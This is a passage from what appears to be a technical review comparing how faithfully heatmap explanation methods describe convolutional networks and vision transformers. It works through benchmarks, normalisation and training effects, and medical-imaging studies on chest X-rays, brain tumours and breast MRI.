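| Swin-B | 0.017 | Plain gradients, 0.159 |
| PVT-v2-B2 | −0.001 | Plain gradients, 0.228 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.002 | RISE, 0.089 |
| MaxViT-S | −0.011 | Plain gradients, 0.307 |

ResNet-50 scores higher than ViT-B/16 with all eleven methods. Rollout and AttnLRP don't help the transformer, scoring −0.120 and −0.025. Rollout's score is the lowest of the thirteen methods on ViT-B/16, and RISE's is the highest, as it was on FunnyBirds.

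However, the result for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 does not hold for all transformers. EfficientViT-B1 has a higher average than ResNet-50 and beats it with eight of the eleven methods. MaxViT-S has the lowest average but also the highest single score, so it ranks first if each network is judged only by its best heatmap. However, picking the highest of eleven noisy scores favours networks whose scores vary widely.

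These numbers are too weak to settle the matter. For Faithfulness Estimate, the Friedman test gave a p-value of 0.011, which rose to 0.055 after correction for testing five scores. Nishankar and colleagues call the result inconclusive. The test also compares methods, not networks, so even a clear result would not show that ResNet-50 is easier to explain than ViT-B/16. The eleven wins are not independent evidence, because they all involve the same two networks and many of the methods are closely related.

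The score also relies on removing pixels, so differences in how well networks tolerate missing pixels can distort it. Nishankar and colleagues took the absolute value of every map before scoring, which halved the score of Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 in the Darmstadt benchmark. Taking absolute values makes pixels that count against the predicted class look important, even though removing them raises the class score. This could explain some of the negative results, such as SmoothGrad's −0.328 on MaxViT-S.

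Size is another possible explanation, since ViT-B/16 has more than three times as many parameters as ResNet-50. The EfficientViT with about 9 million parameters beats the one with 24 million in nine of eleven cases. But PVT-v2-B2 is about as large as ResNet-50 and averages zero. Nishankar and colleagues say their design cannot separate architecture from size, and they draw conclusions only about which methods fail where, not about how badly.

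### The number of images

The average Faithfulness Correlation scores are more scattered than chance would explain if each came from 1,000 images. Chance should move such an average by only about 0.007 (the standard deviation across images, 0.23, divided by the square root of 1,000), but the 88 averages for the shared methods typically lie about 0.03 from zero. Chance would produce that much scatter if each average came from roughly 50 images.

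All 33 box scores for PVT-v2-B2, MobileViT-v2 and EfficientViT-B1 are even hundredths, such as 0.62 or 0.90. A test on 50 images can give only even hundredths, but 1,000 images would almost certainly give some odd ones. Nishankar and colleagues state that they used all 1,000 images for every score, and the reason for the pattern is unclear. They also ran the benchmark with only one random seed. Small gaps between networks are therefore less reliable than the stated sample size suggests.

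### A second benchmark with deletion and insertion

Kowsar and colleagues used different faithfulness scores on a similar pair of networks. They tested eleven methods on ResNet-50 and ViT-Base with 5,000 ImageNet pictures, leaving out those the network misclassified. Their methods overlap with the August benchmark's but include several more variants of Integrated Gradients.

ResNet-50 had the better deletion score with ten of the eleven methods, while ViT-Base had the better insertion score with seven. With Integrated Gradients, for example, deletion was 0.055 on ResNet-50 and 0.143 on ViT-Base (lower is better), and insertion was 0.320 on ResNet-50 and 0.404 on ViT-Base (higher is better). A difference in how well the two networks tolerate having parts of the image removed could explain this split.

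Grad-CAM reversed the pattern on both tests. Its insertion score was 0.630 on ResNet-50 and 0.525 on ViT-Base, and its deletion score was 0.165 on ResNet-50 and 0.138 on ViT-Base. One of the eleven methods, which integrates gradients along random directions, serves as a rough lower bound. On insertion, Grad-CAM beat it by 0.481 on ResNet-50 and by 0.285 on ViT-Base. On deletion, Grad-CAM beat it on ViT-Base but did worse on ResNet-50. Even with this baseline subtracted, Grad-CAM's maps are better on ResNet-50 by the insertion test and better on ViT-Base by the deletion test.

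### Whether Grad-CAM is the same method on both networks

Grad-CAM has no agreed version for transformers. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a closely related method to transformers. Of these, 101 cited only the original Grad-CAM paper or other methods designed for convolutional networks. Only 26 justified their adaptation or explicitly relied on earlier work that described one, and those 26 used 13 distinct adaptations.

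Some adaptations of Grad-CAM to vision transformers treat the numbers in each patch token as feature maps, which stays fairly close to the original method. Others multiply the attention weights by their gradients. Chefer and colleagues use attention weights, while the August benchmark uses patch tokens, so their Grad-CAM results are not directly comparable.

Grad-CAM can produce at least 144 different maps for one prediction by a single ViT-B/16. The model has twelve layers, and Wall and colleagues identify six places in each layer from which Grad-CAM could take its features. The weights can come from the gradients of the patch tokens or from the gradient of the class token. In their example, a photograph of a terrier, some maps mark the dog, others mark its surroundings, and a few look almost inverted. Maps from the middle layers often look more sensible than those from the last layer.

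Nishankar and colleagues did not test which version of Grad-CAM is the most faithful, and one photograph is not enough to tell how often the versions' maps disagree. But a researcher who tries several versions and publishes the most convincing one could easily make a transformer look more explainable than it is. Nishankar and colleagues avoided this by using the standard layer of a popular software package without searching for a better one, though this may be a poor version of Grad-CAM for ViT-B/16.

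The choice of software alone can reverse a result. In the main benchmark, Grad-CAM's stability score (lower is more stable) was 0.27 on ResNet-50 and 1.94 on ViT-B/16, which makes the transformer's maps look seven times less stable. In the rerun on 100 images with different code, the average was 0.32 on ResNet-50 and 0.27 on ViT-B/16. Kowsar and colleagues also found Grad-CAM more stable on the transformer, with a score of 0.400 versus 0.575 on ResNet-50.

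The problem also affects SmoothGrad on a convolutional network. In Nishankar and colleagues' results for ResNet-50, SmoothGrad was the second most stable of the eleven shared methods, but in Kowsar and colleagues' results it was the least stable. Grad-CAM++, however, was unstable on ViT-B/16 with both pieces of code.

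## Whether attention is the cause: normalisation, training and size

ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 differ in more than attention. They normalise their internal values differently, and researchers usually train them with different recipes and amounts of data. Any of these differences could change a heatmap. ConvNeXt has no attention but still scored close to Swin in the COSE table, which is an early hint that attention may not be the cause.

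In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li try to separate these causes by comparing 13 networks. All except VGG-19 and the original ResNet-50 have 19 to 28 million parameters and classify 79.8% to 82.1% of ImageNet images correctly, so neither size nor accuracy can explain much of the difference among these 11.

### Counting sufficient sets of patches

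Instead of drawing one heatmap per image, Jiang and colleagues look for all the small sets of patches that are enough for a confident prediction:

1. Divide the image into a 7 by 7 grid of patches.
2. Search for sets of patches that keep the predicted class at 90% or more of its original probability when the rest of the image is blurred. Keep only minimal sets, meaning those with no smaller subset that also reaches 90%.
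3. Delete one patch from a minimal set, then another, and follow every branch until the probability falls below half of its original value.
4. Count the subsets along the way that stay above 50%, 60%, 70% or 80%. These subsets are the "sub-explanations".

The search follows only the five most promising candidates at each step, so it can miss some sets.

Suppose two networks each assign a probability of 0.9 to the correct label for a photograph of a bird, and only four patches matter: the beak, eye, wing and tail. One network starts at 0.1 and gains 0.2 with each visible patch. Its only minimal set contains all four patches, because three give only 0.7. Ten subsets of that set stay above half of 0.9, four with three patches and six with two. Jiang and colleagues call this behaviour compositional, meaning that many parts jointly raise the confidence and losing one lowers it only somewhat.

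The other network outputs 0.9 if both the beak and the eye are visible, or both the wing and the tail, and 0.1 otherwise. It has two minimal sets of two patches each and no sub-explanations. This behaviour is disjunctive, meaning that any one of several small sets is enough for a high output, but an incomplete set leaves the output low.

Jiang and colleagues ran the search on 5,000 ImageNet images. The table shows averages per image. "Distilled" transformers learned partly by imitating a convolutional network.

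| Network | Minimal sets | Patches per set | Sub-explanations above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet-50, original training | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet-50, three newer versions | 9.5–11.0 | 5.9–6.4 | 332–592 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| Nest-T (transformer) | 7.2 | 8.8 | 6,006 |
| PiT-S (transformer) | 7.9 | 7.5 | 3,862 |
| DeiT-S | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
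| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |
| PiT-S, distilled | 10.1 | 5.9 | 334 |
| LeViT-256, distilled | 12.6 | 5.5 | 254 |

Ordinary transformers have thousands of sub-explanations and ResNets have hundreds. DeiT-S and one of the newer ResNet-50s, the closest match in the study, differ in accuracy by only 0.1 points, but DeiT-S has 2,408 sub-explanations and the ResNet-50 has 569. Retraining does not remove the gap. Over three training runs, Swin-T averaged 6,349 with a standard deviation of 488, while a ResNet-50 with a modern recipe averaged 214 with a standard deviation of 68.

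But the models do not split by whether they use attention. ConvNeXt-T, which has no attention, behaves like the transformers. DeiT-S and PiT-S lose most of their sub-explanations when distilled, although they keep their attention layers.

At the strictest threshold, 80%, DeiT-S has only 72 sub-explanations, fewer than any of the three newer ResNet-50s. The averages can't describe a typical image. Nine sets of eight patches have 2,286 smaller subsets in total, less than a third of the average for Swin-T, so a minority of images with very large sets probably raises the averages, unless the program counted some subsets more than once. The term "disjunctive" fits the newer ResNets and the distilled transformers better than VGG-19 and the original ResNet-50, which have the fewest alternative sets.

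### Batch normalisation against layer normalisation

To find the cause, Jiang and colleagues changed ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T one part at a time and retrained them. They began with the receptive field, the area of the image that can influence one cell, by cutting ConvNeXt's filters to 3 by 3 cells and Swin's attention windows to 4 by 4 in the first two stages. Then they replaced the normalisation. These are the sub-explanations above 50%:

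| Version | ConvNeXt-T | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| Original, layer normalisation | 5,360 | 7,268 |
| Smaller receptive field | 3,090 | 4,276 |
| Smaller receptive field, group normalisation | 7,477 | 7,039 |
| Smaller receptive field, batch normalisation | 673 | 943 |

Shrinking the receptive field removed about 40% of the sub-explanations. Switching from layer to batch normalisation removed almost 80% of the remainder, in both networks. Accuracy never fell by more than 1.3 points.

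Batch normalisation, which ResNet-50 uses, rescales each channel (the output of one filter) separately. Layer normalisation rescales all the channels together, and group normalisation rescales them in groups. Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation lets a few strong channels dominate the prediction because it does not keep the channels in proportion to one another. The strongest channels in the last block were more dominant with batch normalisation, but this is only a correlation.

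The Swin result is strong evidence against attention as the main cause, since the network kept its attention and its count still fell to about an eighth of the original. However, Jiang and colleagues did not test the reverse by giving a ResNet-50 layer normalisation to see whether it would become compositional. The distilled DeiT-S also shows that training can make a network with layer normalisation behave much like a ResNet.

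None of this measures faithfulness directly. Hesse and colleagues found that removing batch normalisation from ResNet-50 raised its single-deletion score. This would make sense if compositional networks respond more predictably to one missing square. ViT-B/16 uses layer normalisation and had the lowest score on the same benchmark, so normalisation cannot be the only influence on the score.

### Blur, grey and the size of the sets

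The counts depend heavily on the filler. Jiang and colleagues repeated the search on four networks, setting the hidden patches to zero, which they call grey:

| Network | Sub-explanations, blur | Sub-explanations, grey | Patches per set, blur | Patches per set, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 297 | 234 | 7.28 | 7.65 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 5,360 | 769 | 6.14 | 6.98 |
| Swin-T | 7,268 | 1,374 | 8.01 | 6.99 |
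| LeViT-256 | 254 | 235 | 5.50 | 6.33 |

Swin-T has 24 times as many sub-explanations as ResNet-50 when masked patches are blurred, but only six times as many when they are grey. It also needs more patches than ResNet-50 for a confident prediction with blur, but fewer with grey. The normalisation experiment was not repeated with grey patches, so it is unclear how much of the 80% effect would remain.

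Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, object to the definition of a sufficient set. If a network gives its top class a probability of only 0.30 on the whole image, a set that yields 0.27 counts as sufficient, even if another class now has 0.50. The objection is stronger for sub-explanations, which need only half the original probability.

They search instead for the smallest group of pixels that keeps the original class on top while every other pixel is zero. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the average group covered these shares of the image, with three networks per family:

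| Family | Share of the image |
|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional) | 23–25% |
| ResNet-152 (convolutional) | 13–14% |
| ViT, large and huge | 10–16% |
| ConvNeXt-V2 (convolutional) | 5–8% |
| EVA (transformer) | 5–7% |

ConvNeXt is again closer to a transformer than to the older convolutional networks. The pixel locations follow the same pattern. Kelly and colleagues measured overlap as twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. ConvNeXt's groups scored 0.304 with ViT and 0.287 with EVA, but only 0.162 with ResNet-152. Part of this gap is due to group size, because a small group and a large one can't overlap fully.

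The networks in this study differ in size and pretraining data, and the largest EVA has about a billion parameters. Kelly and colleagues also think that the size of a group indicates how well a network copes with mostly blank images. A small group may therefore mean that the network tolerates removal, and it is little evidence of whether a heatmap is faithful.

### Several sufficient regions, one heatmap

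Jiang and colleagues point out that an ordinary heatmap gives only one explanation per image. The implication for faithfulness tests is inferred from their definitions, and they did not test it. The two invented bird networks illustrate the problem.

Removing any one of the four patches lowers the compositional network's probability from 0.9 to 0.7 but does not change the disjunctive network's probability. A test that removes one patch at a time would therefore miss all four patches in the disjunctive network.

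Shapley values do better and mark the right patches, but they also fail to show that one network needs all four patches and the other needs only two. The four patches play equal roles in each network and together account for a rise of 0.8, so each gets 0.2 on both networks.

On the disjunctive network, no single heatmap ranking gets the best score on both the deletion and insertion tests. A ranking that starts with the beak and the wing does best on deletion, because removing those two patches breaks both pairs, while one that starts with the beak and the eye does best on insertion, because they complete a pair. On the compositional network, every ordering of the four patches scores the same. If real networks differ in this way, some of the gaps between their scores come from how they combine evidence, even when the heatmaps are equally good.

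### Showing one network another network's regions

Jiang and colleagues also asked whether different networks use the same parts of an image, with a procedure they call cross-testing:

1. Make a heatmap for one network with iGOS++, on a grid of 28 by 28 cells.
2. Run the insertion test on a second network, in the order of the first network's heatmap, to get a score s.
3. Convert it to (s − b)/(t − b), where t is the second network's average confidence on intact images and b its average confidence on fully blurred ones.

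The last step corrects for some of the difference in confidence between networks. A score of 1 means that the second network was on average as confident as with the whole image. These are the results for four of the networks:

| Network tested | ResNet-50's map | ConvNeXt-T's map | Swin-T's map | DeiT-S's map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.926 | 0.719 | 0.767 | 0.758 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.821 | 0.947 | 0.796 | 0.783 |
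| Swin-T | 0.818 | 0.749 | 0.943 | 0.788 |
| DeiT-S | 0.854 | 0.789 | 0.848 | 1.008 |

Each network responds best to its own map, so each map contains something specific to its network. Jiang and colleagues plotted all their networks by similarity and found separate clusters for older convolutional networks, newer ones, ConvNeXts, ordinary transformers and distilled transformers. They conclude that these groups use partly different features.

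The individual scores support this less clearly. Swin-T's map works better on DeiT-S than on ResNet-50, as expected if transformers resembled each other, but ResNet-50's map works better on Swin-T than DeiT-S's does. The maps of the older convolutional networks work fairly well on every network. Jiang and colleagues suggest this may be because the older networks rely on a smaller set of features that the newer ones also use.

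Retraining alone also makes a difference. Exchanging maps between Swin-Ts trained from different random starts gave a score of 0.869, with a standard deviation of 0.052. Swin-T's score with ResNet-50's map is only about one standard deviation lower. If two networks use different regions of an image, their faithful heatmaps should differ, so a disagreement between a transformer's map and a convolutional network's map is not a sign that either is wrong.

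### One frozen network, two heatmaps

Training can change heatmaps even when nearly all of the network stays the same. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) froze pretrained networks and trained only a new last layer. They used either the usual cross-entropy loss, which uses a softmax over all the classes, or binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no prediction.

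They arranged pictures of different classes in a grid and measured how much of a heatmap's positive value fell on the picture of the class it was meant to explain. For a ResNet-50 pretrained with DINO and explained with LRP, switching to binary cross-entropy raised this share from 52% to 92%. For one pretrained on captions with CLIP, it rose from 19% to 51%. For a ViT-B/16 pretrained with labels and explained with the method of Chefer and colleagues, the share rose by 15.7 points, while the classifier's accuracy changed by only 0.4 points.

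The likely reason is that adding the same amount to every class score doesn't change the output of a softmax. If a last layer adds 3 points to every class whenever an image contains grass, the probabilities stay the same, but the "dog" score now rises with grass, and a heatmap that starts from that score will mark the grass. Gairola and colleagues built two last layers that give identical probabilities for every image, yet the LRP maps for the two layers had 65.7% and 11.9% of their value on the correct picture. Binary cross-entropy penalises such shared additions.

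These are mainly localisation results, and Grad-CAM did not improve consistently on ordinary networks. Rollout gained between 0.4 and 4.8 points on ViT-B/16, which is odd because plain rollout does not use the last layer. The test images or the version of rollout may have differed. Even so, researchers who compare a transformer trained with one loss to a convolutional network trained with the other could easily mistake the effect of the loss for an effect of attention.

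Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, again found that attention maps vary with pretraining. Among "Base"-size transformers, the last layer's score for locating objects in 2,000 ImageNet images was 79.9% with DINO, 69.8% with DINOv2, 68.9% with CLIP and 51.6% with DeiT's supervised training.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) fine-tunes ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 with the same recipe. It produces a related kind of heatmap, which shows the pixels that link a prediction to a particular training image. Only the transformer's maps look blocky, which the paper attributes to the step that turns patches into tokens, before any attention. However, the paper compares the maps only visually and gives no faithfulness score.

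### Larger networks and pretrained ones

Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, tested size and pretraining with 11 networks. They trained seven from scratch, all ResNets and DenseNets of different depths. The others were a pretrained ResNet-50, a pretrained DenseNet-121, ViT-B/16 and the larger ViT-L/16. They used photographs of pets and two collections of chest X-rays, one for COVID-19 and one for collapsed lungs. All were in greyscale, and people had outlined the animal or the diseased area.

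The five heatmap methods were plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, Grad-CAM and feature permutation, which swaps a patch with the same patch from other images and measures how the output changes. Both the study's scores measure localisation rather than faithfulness. If the outline contains K pixels, relevance rank accuracy is the share of the K top-scored pixels that lie inside it. Dual-polarity precision averages the share of positive values inside the outline and the share of negative values outside it.

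Cedro and Chlebus ran 90 tests for an effect of size within a family of networks and found a significant difference in 42. The largest network came first in 11 of those. If size had no effect, the largest would come first by chance in a quarter of the tests with four ResNets, a third of those with three DenseNets and half of those with two transformers. The results therefore give no sign that larger networks localise better. Most of the differences were very small.

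Pretraining had no consistent effect either. The pretrained network did better in 15 of 60 tests, the network trained from scratch did better or tied in 15, and there was no significant difference in the other 30. The pretrained DenseNet-121 failed to converge on two of the three collections, which weakens the evidence from that network.

The study has no transformer trained from scratch, so the fairest comparison of the two families is between the pretrained ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, though these also differ in size and amount of pretraining data. The table gives their relevance rank accuracy, where higher is better. The last row is the approximate score of a random map, which equals the average share of the image inside the outline.

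| Method | Pets, ResNet-50 | Pets, ViT-B/16 | COVID-19, ResNet-50 | COVID-19, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature permutation | 0.372 | 0.338 | 0.292 | 0.302 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.458 | 0.313 | 0.266 | 0.195 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.356 | 0.348 | 0.198 | 0.213 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.201 | 0.211 |
| Plain gradients | 0.367 | 0.343 | 0.247 | 0.293 |
| Random map | 0.297 | 0.297 | 0.181 | 0.181 |

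ResNet-50 scores highest on the pet images with every method, and ViT-B/16 scores highest on the COVID-19 X-rays with every method except Grad-CAM. Many scores are not far above those of a random map. On the X-rays of collapsed lungs, where the outlines cover only 1.4% of the image, no network scores above 0.033 with any method.

Grad-CAM is the only method that clearly separates the families. Both transformers score below all nine convolutional networks on the pets and on the COVID-19 X-rays. This probably has more to do with how Grad-CAM was adapted to transformers than with transformers themselves. Cedro and Chlebus took Grad-CAM's features from a normalisation step that comes after the last attention operation. If the classifier uses only the class token, the gradient there should be zero for every patch, as it is at the final layer's output. The transformers' scores fit this explanation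 because they are almost the same as a random map's. The transformers' Grad-CAM maps also hardly changed when Cedro and Chlebus shuffled the pixels of the pet photographs. The average difference was 0.000, compared with 0.030 for the pretrained ResNet-50.

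## Comparisons on medical images

Cedro and Chlebus could score heatmaps on X-rays because people had already outlined the diseased areas. Such outlines make it easy to compare networks on medical images, but only on how well their heatmaps locate disease.

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a tube into the chest, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (Wollek, Graf and colleagues, 2023) found that some heatmaps from its vision transformer marked the tube. Such a heatmap may be faithful and still overlap little with the labelled region, like the grass heatmap for the cow photograph.

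*Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested the two properties separately in vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about images. The study compared heatmaps with radiologists' marks on chest X-rays, and hid small patches to find out which ones changed the output. None of the models both used the image and directed its attention to the patches that affected its output. Two ordinary X-ray classifiers passed the same tests, so the tests were not impossibly strict.

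### Attention maps and Grad-CAM on chest X-rays

One of the most favourable results for transformers comes from Park, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Self-evolving vision transformer for chest X-ray diagnosis through knowledge distillation*. They trained networks to detect tuberculosis, and a clinician marked the lesions on 30 X-rays. Like Kelly and colleagues, they used the Dice score, here to measure how closely the transformer's attention and a convolutional network's Grad-CAM maps overlapped with the marked lesions. The transformer averaged 0.622 and the convolutional network 0.373, where higher is better.

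This comparison favours the transformer. Park and colleagues used the attention head that matched the lesions best, whereas Grad-CAM gives only one map. They also chose the cut-off that gave the best match for each kind of map, 0.1 for attention and 0.6 for Grad-CAM. The transformer's training combined labels with a method based on DINO, which tends to produce attention maps that follow objects. Since the networks, heatmap methods and possibly the effects of training all differ, the comparison can't show that attention alone explains the gap, and it measures only localisation.

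A much larger study used Grad-CAM on both networks and got the opposite result. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) compares the convolutional DenseNet-121 with ViT-B/16 on X-rays from the United States and Vietnam. The scores are the share of findings for which the heatmap's highest point fell inside the area that radiologists had marked:

| Source of the X-rays | Findings | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B/16 |
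|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Clinical Center | 191 | 0.487 | 0.188 |
| Stanford Hospital | 827 | 0.541 | 0.368 |
| Two hospitals in Vietnam | 1,243 | 0.327 | 0.224 |

On 520 of the Stanford findings, radiologists also picked the most representative point. They hit the marked area 88.8% of the time, compared with 57.5% for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for ViT-B/16. Scores also varied a lot with the type of finding. DenseNet-121 scored 0.964 for enlarged hearts in the NIH images, presumably in part because a heart is a large target.

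If a network detects a disease from the lesion itself, its heatmaps should be better on the findings it detects than on those it misses. This was true of DenseNet-121, whose score on the Stanford images rose from 0.541 for all findings to 0.687 for those it detected. The score for ViT-B/16 fell from 0.368 to 0.151. The transformer may have used evidence outside the lesions, but the study attributes the drop to Grad-CAM explaining the transformer poorly. Similarly, *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Disease Detection* (2025) describes a vision transformer's Grad-CAM maps of retinal photographs as cluttered and hard to interpret.

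### Six networks on brain tumours

*Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (Asare, 2026) helps separate the effect of the network from that of the heatmap method. Asare trained two convolutional networks and four transformers to classify brain scans as showing one of three kinds of tumour or none. All six had between 94.5% and 95.6% accuracy, so differences in accuracy can't explain much of any difference between their heatmaps. Two of the transformers had special pretraining, DINOv2-L on images without labels and MedSigLIP on medical images paired with text.

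The heatmap methods included Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and LIME. For ViT-L/16, Asare took Grad-CAM's features from the second-to-last block, because no gradient reaches the patches at the end of the network. As a separate check, Asare blanked out one patch at a time and recorded how far the probability of the correct class fell. The table shows the share of each map's total value inside the expert tumour outline, averaged over 40 images. The tumours covered about 2.1% of the area of these images, which is what a flat map would score.

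| Network | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | Blanking out patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-M (convolutional) | 11.0% | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny (convolutional) | 9.6% | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Swin-V2-S | 6.4% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| ViT-L/16 | 6.1% | 4.0% | 5.3% |
| DINOv2-L | 1.3% | 5.3% | 8.5% |
| MedSigLIP | 2.6% | 5.4% | 4.0% |

Both convolutional networks beat all four transformers with Grad-CAM, but two of the transformers, DINOv2-L and MedSigLIP, come first with Integrated Gradients. The effect of the method is clearest for DINOv2-L, which has the lowest share on the tumour with Grad-CAM but the highest when patches are blanked out. Hiding the tumour evidently affected its predictions, so its Grad-CAM maps were a poor guide to what it used. Blanking out patches is also an imperfect test, because networks differ in how well they tolerate missing patches, but that would hardly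 explain why the effects were concentrated on the tumour.

Asare also found that the Grad-CAM maps of ViT-L/16, DINOv2-L and MedSigLIP had 33% to 42% of their value in the outer 10% of the image, compared with under 4% for the other three networks. If the outer 10% means a strip one-tenth of the image's width on each side, it covers 36% of the area, so these maps have about as much value there as a flat map would. It would then be misleading to describe them as "highlighting the border".

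Blanking out everything except the brain lowered DINOv2-L's accuracy only from 94.8% to 94.4%, even though about 60% of the value in its Grad-CAM maps lay outside the brain. This also suggests that the maps are unfaithful, but the evidence is fairly weak because the background of a brain scan is already mostly dark.

None of the networks located tumours well. The best result came from DINOv2-L with blanked-out patches, where the highest point of the map fell inside the tumour in only 27.5% of 40 images. The best Grad-CAM result was ConvNeXt's, at 25.5% of 165 images. Only six of those 165 images had no near-duplicates in the training data and came from patients who did not appear there, so the results may differ on new patients.

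### Pneumonia without lesion marks

In *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays Using Deep Neural Network*, Shahi and Bagale (2025) ran Grad-CAM on six convolutional networks and ViT-B/16. Their X-rays had no lesion annotations, so they drew one rough lung region for all images and measured how much of the strongest fifth of each heatmap fell inside it.

For bacterial pneumonia, ViT-B/16 scored 0.605, higher than ResNet-50 (0.320) and every other convolutional network except MobileNet-V3 (0.693). For viral pneumonia, it scored 0.381, in the middle of a range from 0.225 to 0.584. The measure can't distinguish a map of the infection from a map of healthy lung beside it, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison with lesion outlines.

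Shahi and Bagale's adaptation of Grad-CAM to the transformer is also doubtful. Like Cedro and Chlebus, they took features from after the final attention operation, where the patch tokens may receive no gradient, so it is unclear what the maps show.

### Stability on skin, eye and lung images

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues trained four convolutional networks and four transformers on photographs of skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays of children. For 100 images per heatmap method, they then searched for tiny changes to the image, at most 2/255 per pixel, that disrupted the heatmap without changing the predicted class.

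The two kinds of network shared no heatmap method. The convolutional networks had eight, including SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM++, while the transformers had only AttnLRP and LibraGrad, both designed for transformers. These are the average similarities (SSIM) between the original and disrupted maps across the four networks and three collections, for two methods from each kind of network. A score of 1 means no change.

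| Method | Networks | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | Transformers | 0.85 |
| SmoothGrad | Convolutional | 0.77 |
| LibraGrad | Transformers | 0.44 |
| Plain gradients | Convolutional | 0.32 |

Transformers have far more stable heatmaps than convolutional networks when AttnLRP is compared with plain gradients, but far less stable ones when LibraGrad is compared with SmoothGrad. The gap between AttnLRP and LibraGrad, the two transformer methods, is about five times the gap between AttnLRP and SmoothGrad.

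The ranking of the methods also depends on the disturbance and the measure. When Repetto and colleagues compressed the skin photographs as JPEG files, LibraGrad did better than AttnLRP at keeping the important regions in roughly the same place, while AttnLRP did better on SSIM. None of these scores measures faithfulness.

### A breast MRI case study

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, show how choices in a faithfulness test can change its result. They used 1,022 breast MRI samples, each labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and kept 116 for testing. Their transformer processes each three-dimensional scan slice by slice, and a second one combines the slices into one prediction.

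They made heatmaps with seven methods and calculated deletion and insertion scores. Four ways of removing patches gave quite different deletion scores. Two of them replaced patches with values far outside the normal range of the scans, called "black" and "white". A third used the lowest value in each image, and the fourth masked attention to the removed patches. Lower is better:

| Method | Black | White | Lowest value | Masked attention |
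|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM (attention × gradient) | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM (a Grad-CAM variant) | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best method beat a random map by only 0.009, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With masked attention, the best methods beat a random map by 0.176. The margin was probably smaller with black patches because their extreme values caused missingness bias. Someone who tested only with black patches could have concluded that none of these heatmaps were useful.

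The choice of score matters less here. Grad-CAM and gradient-weighted rollout tie on the full deletion test with masked attention. Rollout is ahead when only the first 30% of removals count (0.110 against Grad-CAM's 0.117), and Grad-CAM is ahead on insertion (0.637 against rollout's 0.621). The confidence intervals overlap in both cases, so the two methods may well be equally good, although Poolpol and colleagues treat this as a change of ranking. Their deletion score for another method, GMAR, with masked attention is also inconsistent, at 0.412 in one table and about 0.445 in another.

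A third problem is that Grad-CAM can target the class whose probability the test measures, while raw attention and ordinary rollout give one map for all classes. To remove this advantage, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the gradient-based maps over all three classes, using absolute gradients. Grad-CAM's deletion score then worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than the scores for raw attention from the last layer (0.407) and ordinary rollout (0.413).

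This suggests that much of Grad-CAM's lead comes from using class information. But averaging also makes Grad-CAM worse at the task it was designed for, and Poolpol and colleagues do not claim that averaging is the best way to remove class information. A doctor who wants to know why a network predicted cancer needs a map for that class, so the original comparison is more relevant in practice.

They recommend masking attention instead of filling patches with a fixed value, and comparing class-specific methods separately from the others. They also advise testing heatmaps numerically before interpreting them clinically, because most of their class-specific maps marked the lesion in an example malignant case but had very different deletion scores.

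The first recommendation helps with choosing a heatmap method for one transformer, but not with comparing the two kinds of network, since a convolutional network has no attention to mask. Sridhar and colleagues also found on chest X-rays that masking is not fully neutral. The breast MRI classifier was only 57% accurate, and Poolpol and colleagues acknowledge that the methods might rank differently on a stronger one.

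### Differences among transformers

Two studies without convolutional networks show how much the results can vary among transformers. They cannot rank transformers against convolutional networks.

Komorowski, Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Explanations of Vision Transformers for Medical Imaging*, trained a base-sized vision transformer to distinguish COVID-19, other lung infections and healthy lungs on X-rays. On 300 images, the average Faithfulness Correlation (higher is better) was 0.16 for the method of Chefer and colleagues, 0.10 for rollout and 0.07 for LIME. For rollout, they used the absolute value of the correlation because its maps do not target a class. This may have inflated rollout's score, since even unrelated maps have an average absolute correlation above zero.

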